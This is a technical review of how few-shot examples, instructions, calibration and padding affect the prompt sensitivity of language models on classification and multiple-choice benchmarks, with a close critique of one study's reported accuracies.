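# In-Context Learning as a Remedy for Underspecified Prompts

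## Underspecified prompts and what an example adds

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People use it by writing a prompt, the text it has to continue. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open the task, the permitted answers, or both. One common remedy is to put a few worked examples before the question, each an input of the same kind with its answer. The model adapts to the task from these examples without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning. They also call the examples demonstrations, exemplars or shots, so prompting without any is "zero-shot" and prompting with a few is "few-shot".

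Researchers disagree about whether examples make a model's answers depend less on the prompt's wording, and whether they do anything that a clear instruction would not do just as well. Most of the research uses text classification, where answers are easy to score as right or wrong. Typical tasks are deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether an article is about sport or business.

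### How a language model classifies

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. To use the model as a classifier, a researcher picks a label word for each class, such as "positive" and "negative". The set of permitted labels is called the label space. The researcher can then get an answer from the probabilities in two ways.

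The usual way is to compare the label tokens. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, write it roughly like this, where *t* is the text, *p(t)* is the text inside its prompt template and *C* is the label space:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} P(\text{next token} = c \mid p(t))$$

The model's answer is the label with the higher probability. If a label word has several tokens, some researchers look only at the first. Others score the whole answer, as Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. For most multiple-choice tasks, they compared likelihood per token to avoid penalizing long answers.

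This comparison ignores everything outside the label space. In an invented example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.0002 and "negative" 0.0001, and spreads the rest over "a", "very", "not" and thousands of other tokens. The prediction is "positive", and it looks fairly confident, at two to one, if the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But the probability mass on answer choices, which is the sum over all permitted labels, right and wrong, is only 0.0003. That sum measures how firmly the prompt has confined the model to the label space, which is separate from discrimination, or how well the model tells the classes apart. A prompt can improve either one without the other.

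The alternative to label comparison is to let the model write and then search its text for a label. This is closer to how people use these systems, but it can mark down a correct answer that is phrased differently. Qian and colleagues gave LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the words "My ACL paper is accepted. It is", and it continued "a very good paper." The continuation is clearly positive, but it contains neither "positive" nor "negative", so a search for those words scores it as a failure. Label comparison, by contrast, always returns an answer, even when the model was about to write something else.

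### One review under three prompts

Take a mildly awkward film review and put it first in a minimal prompt, the bare kind that experimenters use to study underspecification:

> The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch. All in all, the film was

Next, an instruction prompt, which states the task and lists the labels:

> Decide whether this sentence is negative or positive about the film. Answer with one of those two words.
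> Sentence: The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch.
> Answer:

Finally, the minimal prompt again, with two examples in front:

> The jokes never land. All in all, the film was negative.
> A warm, clever script. All in all, the film was positive.
> The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch. All in all, the film was

The minimal prompt does not indicate that the task is sentiment classification, so "fun", "too long", "a pleasant surprise" and "shot in Prague" are all decent continuations. The labels also fit the sentence poorly, since few people write that a film "was negative". A low probability for "negative" may therefore reflect English usage as much as any judgement of the film.

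The instruction specifies the task, the set of labels, and the output format. The model may not follow that format, especially if it is a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. For either kind of model, the instruction doesn't specify how to handle a mixed review.

The examples show two label words and show that one word and a full stop complete the sentence. They do not show that the list of labels is complete, since a third class, "mixed", would be compatible with both, and the model must still infer the task. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) gives a case where that inference fails. One text praises the best pizza the writer ever had, and another, with a different label, complains that better sushi costs half as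 much. A third text, which calls a pizza average and not worth the price, would get the first label if the task is to sort by food and the second if it is to sort by whether the text mentions prices. One sentence of instruction would settle which task is meant, but the two examples, though correct, do not.

Examples have an advantage over instructions when a format is hard to describe. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model must supply. Nothing in a passage indicates that the answer must be the last word of the sentence, so a language model also assigns probability to other reasonable continuations. Accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% when the task was recast as fill-in-the-blank questions with several solved examples. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, and Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognise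 the pattern. The zero-shot prompt also used a different layout, so the ten-point gain is not due to the examples alone.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or accuracy change when the prompt is reworded or reformatted without changing its meaning. The standard test is to run the same questions through a set of prompts, often ten or a dozen, and record the accuracy under each. The most common summary is the standard deviation of those accuracies. The gap between the best and worst accuracy is easier to picture, but it depends on only two of the prompts and cannot shrink as more are added.

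Both summaries can miss a good deal. Imagine two prompts that each score 80% on a hundred yes-or-no questions, with the twenty errors falling on different questions. The accuracies are identical, so the deviation and the spread are zero, yet forty answers have changed. Hence a third family of measures, which goes question by question:

- *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts the share of questions for which a set of paraphrases produces at least two different labels.
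- *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the complement of this, the share of inputs with the same prediction under every template.
- *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) takes every pair of prompts for a question, records the difference in correctness (0 or 1), and averages over pairs and then over questions. The imaginary case above would score 0.4.
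- Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, take one minus the share of the most common prediction. They perturb the input text and hold the prompt fixed, so their figures describe a related but different kind of instability.

These numbers are not interchangeable, because a per-question figure rises as paraphrases are added and a per-pair figure does not. *PSF-Med* (2026), on models that answer questions about medical images, reports both for one model on chest X-rays. With three paraphrases per question, at least one changed the answer for 12.4% of questions, while an individual paraphrase changed the answer only 4.8% of the time.

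How the experimenter scores the answer matters at least as much. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2 with 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When they scored answers by the likelihood of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. They conclude that much reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. The accuracy figures support this, but their human check complicates it. Although accuracy hardly changed, only 86% of Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions kept the same verdict under all 12 templates.

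Low sensitivity also does not guarantee good performance. A model that answers "positive" to every review has zero sensitivity but only 50% accuracy on a balanced test set.

### Where the bare prompts came from

The minimal style has two origins, both from 2020. In one, Schick and Schütze turned restaurant reviews into fill-in-the-blank exercises such as "All in all, it was ___", with five words from "terrible" to "great" standing for the star ratings. They then trained their model further on these patterns, so it didn't have to infer the task from the pattern alone.

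The more influential source is the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues tested how much a base model could pick up from its prompt. Many of their prompts were very bare. For translation with examples, the prompt was a series of sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its translation, with the last translation left out. The examples made the task clear enough. Without examples, they instead asked a question that named the target language, and they defined zero-shot as giving the model an instruction and no demonstrations. Some prompts for other tasks listed the possible labels, for instance by ending a question with "True, False, or Neither?"

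Later studies kept the bare prompt style but often dropped the examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) wrote 15 film-review formats for GPT-3, meant for use with examples, and several of them don't name the labels. Qian and colleagues ran more than 30 templates per dataset without examples, including "All in all, the film was". In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, which reports the most direct test of the matter, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that many sensitivity studies inherited their prompts from the GPT-3 paper. This seems right about the style of the prompts, but these studies kept a few-shot layout while leaving out the examples.

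Researchers had understandable reasons to keep using underspecified prompts. Reusing known prompts makes results comparable with older ones. Label comparison also hides the problem, because it returns a class however little probability the model gives the labels. As a result, some of what the literature reports as model fragility may come from prompts that didn't properly specify the task.

### Two comparisons, and what might explain a gain

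Whether examples help therefore depends on the prompt they are compared with. Let *M*ₖ be accuracy with a minimal prompt and *k* examples, and let *I*ₖ be accuracy with an instruction prompt and *k* examples. The gain over a minimal prompt is *M*ₖ − *M*₀. The gain over a clear instruction is *I*ₖ − *I*₀ if the examples are added to the instruction, or *M*ₖ − *I*₀ if they replace it.

Much of the older evidence provides only the first of these. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on film-review sentences, the largest GPT-3 scored 71.6% with a prompt that gave the review and the word "Sentiment:", and 93.3% on average when a single example preceded it. We can't tell whether a sentence listing "Positive" and "Negative" would have raised the score as much, because the tests didn't include such a prompt.

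If examples do help, there are several candidate reasons, and they predict different things.

Examples in a prompt may help by identifying the task. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns something new from its prompt or recognises a pattern from training. If it recognises a pattern, the examples only show which existing ability to use, and a good instruction should make most of them redundant.

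Examples may show the model which labels and format to use. In that case, the probability mass on the answer choices should jump, and scores from text search should improve much more than scores from label comparison, while discrimination should barely improve. But examples do not always establish the labels. Lu and colleagues found that Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model family from Google, failed to answer with the digits 0 and 1 when the examples used them but no instruction explained them.

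Examples may also shift the balance between labels, for better or worse. Zhao and colleagues gave a smaller GPT-3 one negative and one positive review as examples and got 88.5% accuracy. When they swapped the order, accuracy fell to 51.3%, which is close to guessing. The task, labels and format stayed the same, so they can't explain the drop. If examples help largely because they happen to improve this balance, then calibration, which corrects label probabilities for a model's bias toward some labels, should give much the same benefit without examples.

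The examples may instead teach the mapping from input to label, as the word "learning" suggests. A model hardly needs this for "positive" and "negative", but it does when the labels are arbitrary symbols or the rule is a private one, such as what a particular office counts as urgent. If so, the answers in the examples have to be correct, whereas under the recognition account they only have to look like the right kind of answer. An experimenter can therefore test the two accounts by keeping the example texts and scrambling their labels.

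## The direct test: minimal and instruction prompts, with and without examples

Pecher and colleagues ran the same questions through the same models using minimal and instruction prompts, each with and without examples, so their study can in principle supply all four accuracies, *M*₀, *M*ₖ, *I*₀ and *I*ₖ. The first version, from February 2026, covers three datasets and three models from the LLaMA family, and gives its accuracies in a table. The revised version, from November 2026, covers seven datasets and five models but shows accuracies only in charts. Readers can therefore check the study's claims against exact numbers only in the first version, and some of those numbers don't match the claims.

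### The set-up

Three of the seven datasets are text classification: SST2 (sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative), AG News (short news items labeled world, sports, business, or science and technology), and ISEAR (sentences expressing one of seven emotions). The other four are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions from 57 fields), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and CommonsenseQA. The models are LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion parameters), LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion), LLaMA-2 (13 billion), Alibaba's Qwen-3 (4 billion), and Google's Gemma-3 (4 billion), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

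Each dataset has ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts. Pecher and colleagues took the minimal prompts from earlier sensitivity studies. Those for SST2 include "All in all, the film was" and "Based on the review, my overall sentiment impression is". The instruction prompts state the task and list the labels, as in "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive". When the researchers couldn't find ten sufficiently different prompts in the literature, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more and checked the results by hand. They treat minimal prompts for multiple-choice questions as an intermediate case, because the question already shows the options.

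The few-shot condition adds two examples per class, for a total of four on SST2, eight on AG News and fourteen on ISEAR. The researchers scored answers both by label comparison and by text search. For the search, the model writes up to 50 tokens and gets no credit if the text contains no label or more than one. For each condition, they report the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the ten prompts.

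They also tried other remedies, including switching to the instruction-tuned model, adding the tags that mark the turns of a chat, applying calibration, and using a padding method from Qian and colleagues. Later sections cover two further analyses, of label probabilities and of the models' internal activations.

### What instructions do on their own

The clearest result in the revised version is for multiple-choice questions, where the spread of accuracy across prompts averages 2–3% for instruction prompts and 20–30% for minimal ones. But mean accuracy is only about 3% higher with instructions. Pecher and colleagues don't define "spread", but it is probably the gap between the best and worst prompts, since a standard deviation of 20 points would normally lower the mean much more. A few bad prompts can produce both figures. For example, if one prompt in ten loses 30 points and the other nine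 lose none, the gap is 30 points and the mean falls by 3.

The first version suggests that something like this happens. It sorts the ten prompts of each kind by whether they gave the labels more or less probability than average, and reports the accuracy of each group. The table shows these accuracies for base models without examples, in per cent, with the higher-probability group first.

| Dataset | Model | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
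|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 52.7 / 22.4 | 57.2 / 56.1 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 45.5 / 24.2 | 45.5 / 43.2 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-2 (13B) | 47.5 / 22.9 | 42.7 / 39.0 |
| SST2 | LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 74.2 / 61.8 | 87.0 / 79.0 |
| SST2 | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 85.5 / 76.0 | 84.3 / 62.0 |
| SST2 | LLaMA-2 (13B) | 78.8 / 68.0 | 78.8 / 60.9 |
| AG News | LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 75.0 / 65.9 | 65.7 / 56.2 |
| AG News | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 72.3 / 53.5 | 46.7 / 33.9 |
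| AG News | LLaMA-2 (13B) | 65.0 / 49.8 | 51.9 / 45.7 |

On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, one group of minimal prompts fails completely in all three models. The other group does about as well as the instruction prompts on LLaMA-3.2 and better than them on LLaMA-2. Instructions here mostly prevent failures and add little to a minimal prompt that already works.

The instruction prompts may be more stable partly because they share an ending. All ten instruction prompts for MMLU in the first version put the question last and then end with "Answer:". Of the minimal prompts, two end with "Answer:", five end with the start of a sentence such as "Everything points to", and three stop at a line break after the options. A letter is not an obvious continuation after a line break, so those three may be the ones that fail. Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the shared ending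 would require giving the minimal prompts a common ending or varying the endings of the instruction prompts.

Some outside evidence suggests that the prompt's ending matters. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how to score multiple-choice answers, used an MMLU template with only a one-line description of the questions at the top and "Answer:" at the bottom, and no request to reply with a letter. Base LLaMA-3.1 scored 61.5% with this template, or 63.9% when the space before the letter was handled differently. Both scores are higher than either group of instruction prompts achieved with the same model. The two studies differ in too many details for the gap to mean much, but a model evidently doesn't need an explicit instruction to score consistently well above chance on such questions.

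Results on text classification are mixed. For LLaMA-3.1 on SST2, even the weaker group of instruction prompts beats the stronger group of minimal ones. On the other two models, instruction prompts have no advantage, and the gap between their two groups is wider. On AG News, they do worse than minimal prompts in every row. In the revised version, instruction prompts also do worse on AG News for all models, and on all three classification datasets for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaMA-2, sometimes with a higher deviation. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have leaked into training, or that smaller and older models handle longer instructions poorly. They note that the problem occurs mostly with base models.

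Another possible explanation is the wording of the AG News prompts. Seven of the ten minimal prompts in the first version call the text news or an article, for example "The news article is about". None of the ten instruction prompts does. They ask for the topic of a "sentence" and list the possible topics, including "world", which is a common newspaper section but an odd topic for a sentence. The instruction prompts therefore give more information about the possible answers but less about the kind of text. Because instruction prompts aren't always more informative than minimal ones, averages over the two groups can show only a limited amount about underspecification.

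The instructions help much more clearly when the model has to write its answer. In that test the minimal prompts often score below chance, which is possible because text without a recognisable label scores zero. As Pecher and colleagues acknowledge, these prompts weren't designed to elicit a label, and the models just continue the text.

### Adding examples to a minimal prompt

According to the revised version, in-context learning gives the largest gain in accuracy and the largest fall in deviation "across all models and datasets", especially with instruction-tuned models. Pecher and colleagues call it the most consistent remedy. The first version's SST2 results support the claim about instruction-tuned models. With minimal prompts and label comparison, putting four examples before the question raises instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1's accuracy from 84.76% to 95.1% and reduces its standard deviation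 across the ten prompts from 4.04 points to 0.38. With the examples in place, the choice of minimal prompt hardly affects accuracy.

The same test on base models goes differently:

| Model on SST2, minimal prompts | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, instruction-tuned | 84.76 (deviation 4.04) | 95.1 (deviation 0.38) |
| LLaMA-3.1, base | 69.21 (deviation 7.25) | 75.07 (deviation 20.02) |
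| LLaMA-3.2, base | 82.6 | 56.57 |

Adding examples raises base LLaMA-3.1's average by almost six points but nearly triples its deviation, so the model becomes more sensitive to prompts by the standard measure. A deviation of 20 points around a mean of 75 is very large for a task where guessing scores about 50%. It is roughly what would result if half the prompts reached 95% and the other half stayed at 55%. A user who picked one of these prompts at random would be more likely than before to get either an excellent result or a useless one.

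Base LLaMA-3.2 gets worse with examples, falling 26 points to a level not far above guessing. The model could clearly do the task, since it scored 82.6% without any help. The examples may have pushed it towards one of the two labels, as may also have happened when Zhao and colleagues reordered GPT-3's examples. The deviations in the table can't show whether this happened, because they measure variation over ten wordings, not over different choices or orders of examples.

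The figures support a claim about instruction-tuned models given minimal prompts, where examples bring a large gain in accuracy and the prompts converge. Extending the claim "across all models and datasets" is too strong. On the simplest dataset in the study, examples did not reduce deviation for one of the two base models in the table and did not raise accuracy for the other. These results are from the first version, which has fewer models, and the revised version may be right that examples help in most cases.

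In the revised version, examples again raise the accuracy of minimal prompts significantly when the models write out their answers. This would be expected if the examples show the model that it should answer with a single label. But minimal prompts with examples are still less accurate than instruction prompts. This comparison is more relevant to someone who reads the model's text instead of its probabilities.

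### Adding examples to an instruction

The difference *I*ₖ − *I*₀ measures what examples add to a prompt that already states the task and the labels. In the first version, base LLaMA-3.1 scores 85.37% on SST2 with instruction prompts alone and 85.11% with examples added, which looks like strong evidence that examples are redundant once the instruction is clear.

This lack of change is suspicious, however, because the label probabilities in the same version barely move either, on SST2 or AG News, in any of the six models. Base LLaMA-2, for example, gives "negative" an average probability of 0.02103 under instruction prompts without examples and 0.02102 with them. Under minimal prompts, the examples raise the same figure from 0.00054 to 0.04553. On MMLU, the examples do change the probabilities under instruction prompts. Even if several labelled film reviews don't improve a model's accuracy,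 they should visibly change the probabilities it assigns to the next word. Most likely, the instruction prompts for SST2 and AG News did not contain the examples when the models ran.

If this inference from the printed figures is right, 85.37% and 85.11% are two measurements of the same condition and provide no evidence on whether examples are redundant. The revised version reports that examples help with both kinds of prompt, but it doesn't give numbers that show how much they help on SST2 or AG News.

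The same problem affects the most surprising comparison in the first version. On AG News, base LLaMA-3.1 reaches 88.56% with minimal prompts and examples, but only 62.85% with instruction prompts and examples. This 26-point gap may reflect missing examples rather than harm from a clear instruction, because 62.85% falls between the averages for the two groups of instruction prompts *without* examples (65.7% and 56.2%). If so, examples did much better than this particular set of instructions, which never mention news. The difference, *M*ₖ − *I*₀, measures the effect of using examples in place of an instruction. It is at least 22 points here and about −10 points on SST2 for the same base model.

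So examples replaced the instruction very successfully on one dataset and poorly on another. The difference makes some sense, because "positive" and "negative" need little explanation. Eight labelled news items show what an editor files under "world" and how to separate business from technology, which the instruction's list of four words does not.

*Mind the Gap* gives a cleaner estimate of what examples add to an adequate prompt, though only for one model and one dataset. On MMLU, putting five solved questions before the template described above raised base LLaMA-3.1's score from 61.47% to 63.90%. With the other treatment of the space, the score rose from 63.93% to 65.78%. These gains of about two points are useful, but much smaller than the gains that examples bring to a prompt that doesn't work.

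### Calibration and padding as rivals

Pecher and colleagues conclude that examples deal with sensitivity as effectively as calibration does. For calibration, they estimated the model's bias toward each label by leaving the input text blank. Calibration did slightly worse than examples overall and was less consistent. On LLaMA-3.1, it was up to 1.5 points better on SST2 and up to 8 points worse on AG News. Examples are also more practical because calibration needs label probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

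Combining instructions and examples brought only minor further improvement, so they infer that both address the same problem. That is plausible, but a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, even if the second remedy addresses a different problem.

Matching calibration is a stronger result if calibration itself works well. Qian and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-2 with their own minimal prompts and found that it raised accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to prompts in place. With an empty string as the neutral text, mean accuracy over seven datasets rose from 56.5% to 62.2%, but the deviation across prompts only fell from 10.2 points to 9.0. With "N/A" as the neutral text, the deviation rose to 14.9.

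Their own method, the third rival, starts from the observation that a model often puts words like "a" or "very" before the one that gives away the class. Ideally, one would find the probability of the label *c* at a later position by considering every possible run of *i* words *w* that could come before it:

$$P(x_{n+i}=c \mid x)=\sum_{w} P(w\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,w)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *n* is its length in tokens, and position *n* is the next token. The sum is far too long to compute. Qian and colleagues approximate it by filling the gap with *i* copies of a placeholder *u*, the token LLaMA-2 reserves for text it cannot read:

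$$P(x_{n+i}=c \mid x)\approx P(c\mid x,\underbrace{u,u,\dots,u}_{i})$$

This type of language model makes a prediction after every token of its input, so one run with 512 placeholders added to the end gives predictions for 513 positions. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they classified each input using the prediction at one chosen position, which is further out for longer inputs. For the 70-billion version, they took a vote over a range of positions and added calibration. They chose the position or range separately for each dataset. The larger model's range was 4 positions on one dataset and 497 on another, although they also report that a single small setting works well on average.

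On the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 80.1% on SST2 and from 55.8% to 80.5% on AG News. Averaged over seven datasets, the deviation across prompts fell from 10.2 points to 0.9. The method works about as well with no prompt, scoring 80.5% on SST2 and 80.3% on AG News when the model sees only the text followed by placeholders. This suggests that the method is stable because, far enough from the prompt, the wording no longer matters and the model relies on a general association between the text and the label words. That association can be enough for sentiment or news topics, but the method offers no way to tell the model about an unusual rule or an arbitrary set of labels.

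Pecher and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. In the first version, base LLaMA-2 with minimal prompts and padding scored 52.78% on SST2 and 41.47% on AG News, below both groups of unpadded minimal prompts on both datasets. With LLaMA-3.2, some results were worse than guessing, and they judge the method unsuitable. Part of the disagreement may come from the implementation. They describe the method as combining the label probabilities over all the padding tokens, whereas the original reads a single chosen position on this size of model. They also note that other model families would need a different empty token. They show that the method is fragile when someone else applies it, which is a serious drawback because the method is meant to reduce fragility.

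Switching to the instruction-tuned model was a strong remedy by itself. In the revised version, it adds roughly 1–15% to accuracy with minimal prompts and 6–21% with instruction prompts. The chat tags helped only when the models wrote out their answers, and lowered accuracy under label comparison.

### How far the results extend

All five models are small. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* finds that sensitivity falls as models within a series grow, so larger models probably have less to gain from any remedy. But large models can still be sensitive. In *Mind the Gap*, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, from a change in how the scorer handled one space.

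That space may have affected this study too. A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front. Most of the prompts that Pecher and colleagues list end in a space, so if they ran them as printed, they scored the label without the space. *Mind the Gap* found that this made results worse for almost every model. It could do more damage in the few-shot condition if the examples contain ordinary text such as "the film was positive", because the label in the examples would then be the token with the space, while the scored label would be the one without it. If this happened, it evidently did not seriously hurt instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1. Whether it contributed to the base models' poor results is unknown.

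The prompts also vary only by whole rewordings, with no separate test of the small changes in punctuation, spacing or capitals that other researchers have found to matter. The instruction prompts don't test changes of layout either. In *Mind the Gap*, putting the options before the question cut LLaMA-3.1's MMLU score from 61.5% to 44.5%. The templates that Hua and colleagues used also switched between lettered and numbered options, and their likelihood scores for Gemma-2 ranged over 65 points even though the model was instruction-tuned. The 2–3% spread for instruction prompts therefore applies to rewording the request and should not be taken as a general figure for how stable a well-specified prompt is.

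The string search also misses correct written answers phrased in other words, so the low scores of minimal prompts partly reflect the scoring rule. On MMLU, the first version searched for capital letters standing alone, so a reply beginning with the article "A" could count as a choice of option A. Pecher and colleagues checked outputs by hand and considered the effect minor. They decided against using a second model as judge because it might add its own biases. Another alternative is an automatic scorer that recognises equivalent expressions. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that such a scorer gave about the same low sensitivity as a judge did.

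Finally, the instruction-tuned models may have seen the test questions in training. Pecher and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that it needn't matter, since they compare minimal and instruction prompts on the same model. The argument holds only if leakage helps both kinds of prompt equally. Training sets for instruction-following usually present a dataset as a request with a list of permitted answers, so a model that had seen SST2 in that form would recognise it more easily from an instruction prompt. Leakage could then account for part of the larger gain that instruction prompts get from instruction tuning. It is less likely to explain the rise from 84.76% to 95.1%, because the model and the test questions stay the same and only the examples are new. However, the examples might also work by helping the model recognise a dataset it has already seen.

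## Other measurements of sensitivity to wording and format

Pecher and colleagues measured sensitivity by how much accuracy varied across ten prompts. Most studies that use other measures also find that examples reduce sensitivity, and the first example usually accounts for most of the reduction. A 2025 study put two examples in every prompt and found that models still reacted strongly to punctuation and spacing. It had no condition without examples, so it can't show whether examples reduced that sensitivity and doesn't contradict the other results.

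### Splitting a score into interactions

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), by Qin, Wang and colleagues, examines the combinations of words that push a model towards its answer. Measures based on answers miss cases where a model gives the same answer to two prompts for different reasons.

The method starts from one number per question, the log odds that the model gives to the correct answer *y\**:

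$$v(x)=\log\frac{p(y^*\mid x)}{1-p(y^*\mid x)}$$

The researchers then blank out words in the question and its options by putting a filler token in their place. They record *v* for every combination of blank and visible words, which means 1,024 versions for an input of ten words. The interaction of a set of words *S* is

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

where *x* with the subscript *S′* is the version in which only the words in *S′* are visible. For two words, this is the score with both visible, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Take the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, with invented numbers. If the score for "beginner" is 0 with neither word visible, 0.2 with "green", 0.3 with "hand" and 2.5 with both, the interaction is 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 2.0. That is the part of the score that belongs to the phrase and to neither word alone.

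The interactions among the visible words and the score of the fully blanked input add up exactly to the model's score. This would hold for any function of the words, so it doesn't show that the model computes in these units. A better argument for the method is that few interactions matter. In the cases that Qin and colleagues plot, the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the model's score on every blanked version. They also allow "or" interactions, which count when at least one word of a set is visible, as with "terrible" and "awful" in a complaint. They divide the score between the two kinds of interaction to minimize the interactions' total size.

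To compare two templates, they rescale the interactions so that the largest has size 1 and keep those above 0.1 under either template. For each one they divide the change by the average size:

$$\frac{|I_S(T)-I_S(\hat T)|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|I_S(T)|+|I_S(\hat T)|\right)}$$

The model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) is the average over interactions, template pairs and questions. An interaction that stays the same contributes 0, one that doubles contributes about 0.67, and one that vanishes or changes sign contributes 2, the maximum.

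Qin and colleagues ran 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in details such as "Answer:" versus "ANSWER::" and "A." versus "A)". Scores ranged from 1.268 for the instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 1.752 for the base 7-billion-parameter Mistral. These scores are high, since every interaction would have to grow or shrink about 4.5-fold for a uniform change to produce even 1.268. When two templates led to different answers, about half of the interactions changed sign and fewer than 7% kept roughly the same strength. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

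Models with a higher IPS give less consistent answers, which suggests that this hidden instability matters somewhat to users, who see only the answers. But a given fall in IPS doesn't translate into a specific number of answers that stop changing.

### What the first example changed

For the few-shot test, Qin and colleagues put one, two or three solved science questions before the query. They wrote each example in the same format as the query, so if the query used "ANSWERS::", the examples did too. IPS fell in every model they tested, and in most models it fell most with the first example. They suggest that a single example is enough to establish the task, after which the model attends less to the template.

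They also sorted interactions by the number of words involved. Interactions among few words (up to a third of the input) were the steadiest to begin with, and examples made them steadier. Interactions among many words (over two thirds) were the least steady, and examples changed them little. Larger model size and instruction tuning had the same pattern of effects.

The method of calculation may explain part of this contrast. The comparison uses percentage changes, which make the same fall look larger from a lower starting value, and the small groups start lower. The formula also adds and subtracts 1,024 scores to get one ten-word interaction, so small random shifts in those scores can build up. The arithmetic alone is therefore likely to cause some instability in the large groups, however the model handles complex questions.

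The large effect of the first example has two other possible explanations, the first of which is regression to the mean. Qin and colleagues wanted the hardest case, so they ran this test only on the two templates whose results had differed most without examples. Chance probably accounted for part of that difference, so it would tend to shrink when measured again, even if nothing had changed. The drop would appear at the first remeasurement, which is the step from no examples to one. It is probably modest here, because the scores average over many questions and the templates differ in both capitals and colons, which gives a real reason for their results to differ. Choosing the pair on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would have settled the matter.

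The other, more troublesome explanation is that an added instruction made the models less sensitive. The few-shot prompts begin with an instruction to choose the single best answer and give only its letter, while the zero-shot templates, as printed, contain no such instruction. If the models ran on those templates, adding the first example also added the first clear instruction, and the test can't separate their effects. The second and third examples added no new instruction and had smaller effects.

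### Measurements from 2024

Two older studies help here, because neither picked out its most sensitive prompts for the few-shot test. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index based on the probability of the model's own answers. They give a model several versions of a prompt and collect its answers. Then they check how much the probability of each answer changes when another version of the prompt takes the place of the one that produced it:

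$$\psi=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\;\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

Here *y* with subscript *j* is the answer to prompt *j*, *L* is its length in tokens, and the mean covers every ordered pair of different prompts. The index is the average of ψ over all questions. A value of 1.1 means the probability typically changes threefold per token, and a value of 0.2 means it changes by about a fifth. The index does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Chatterjee and colleagues object to accuracy-based measures because they do not distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

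Each MMLU question had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with altered templates and 20 with the question paraphrased by GPT-3.5. Every prompt, with or without examples, began with the same line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject. This avoids the problem with the instruction in the interaction study. The table shows the index for templates and paraphrases by number of examples, for models with 7 billion parameters.

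| Model | Change | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | template | 1.120 | 0.513 | 0.482 | 0.554 |
| Llama-2-chat | template | 0.809 | 0.357 | 0.272 | 0.249 |
| Mistral | template | 1.222 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.230 |
| Mistral-Instruct | template | 1.464 | 1.387 | 1.128 | 1.101 |
| Llama-2 | paraphrase | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2-chat | paraphrase | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
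| Mistral | paraphrase | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Mistral-Instruct | paraphrase | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.086 |

One example reduces sensitivity to paraphrase by a third to more than three quarters, and more examples don't reduce it further. Sensitivity to spelling errors follows the same pattern, but the reductions are smaller. One example also more than halves sensitivity to the choice of template in three of the four models. In the fourth, Mistral-Instruct, that sensitivity falls by 5% after one example and 25% after three, so the general conclusion that a single example makes a huge difference does not hold for this model.

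The table also shows that templates are much harder to handle than paraphrases. The lowest template score with examples (0.200) is higher than the highest paraphrase score without examples (0.160).

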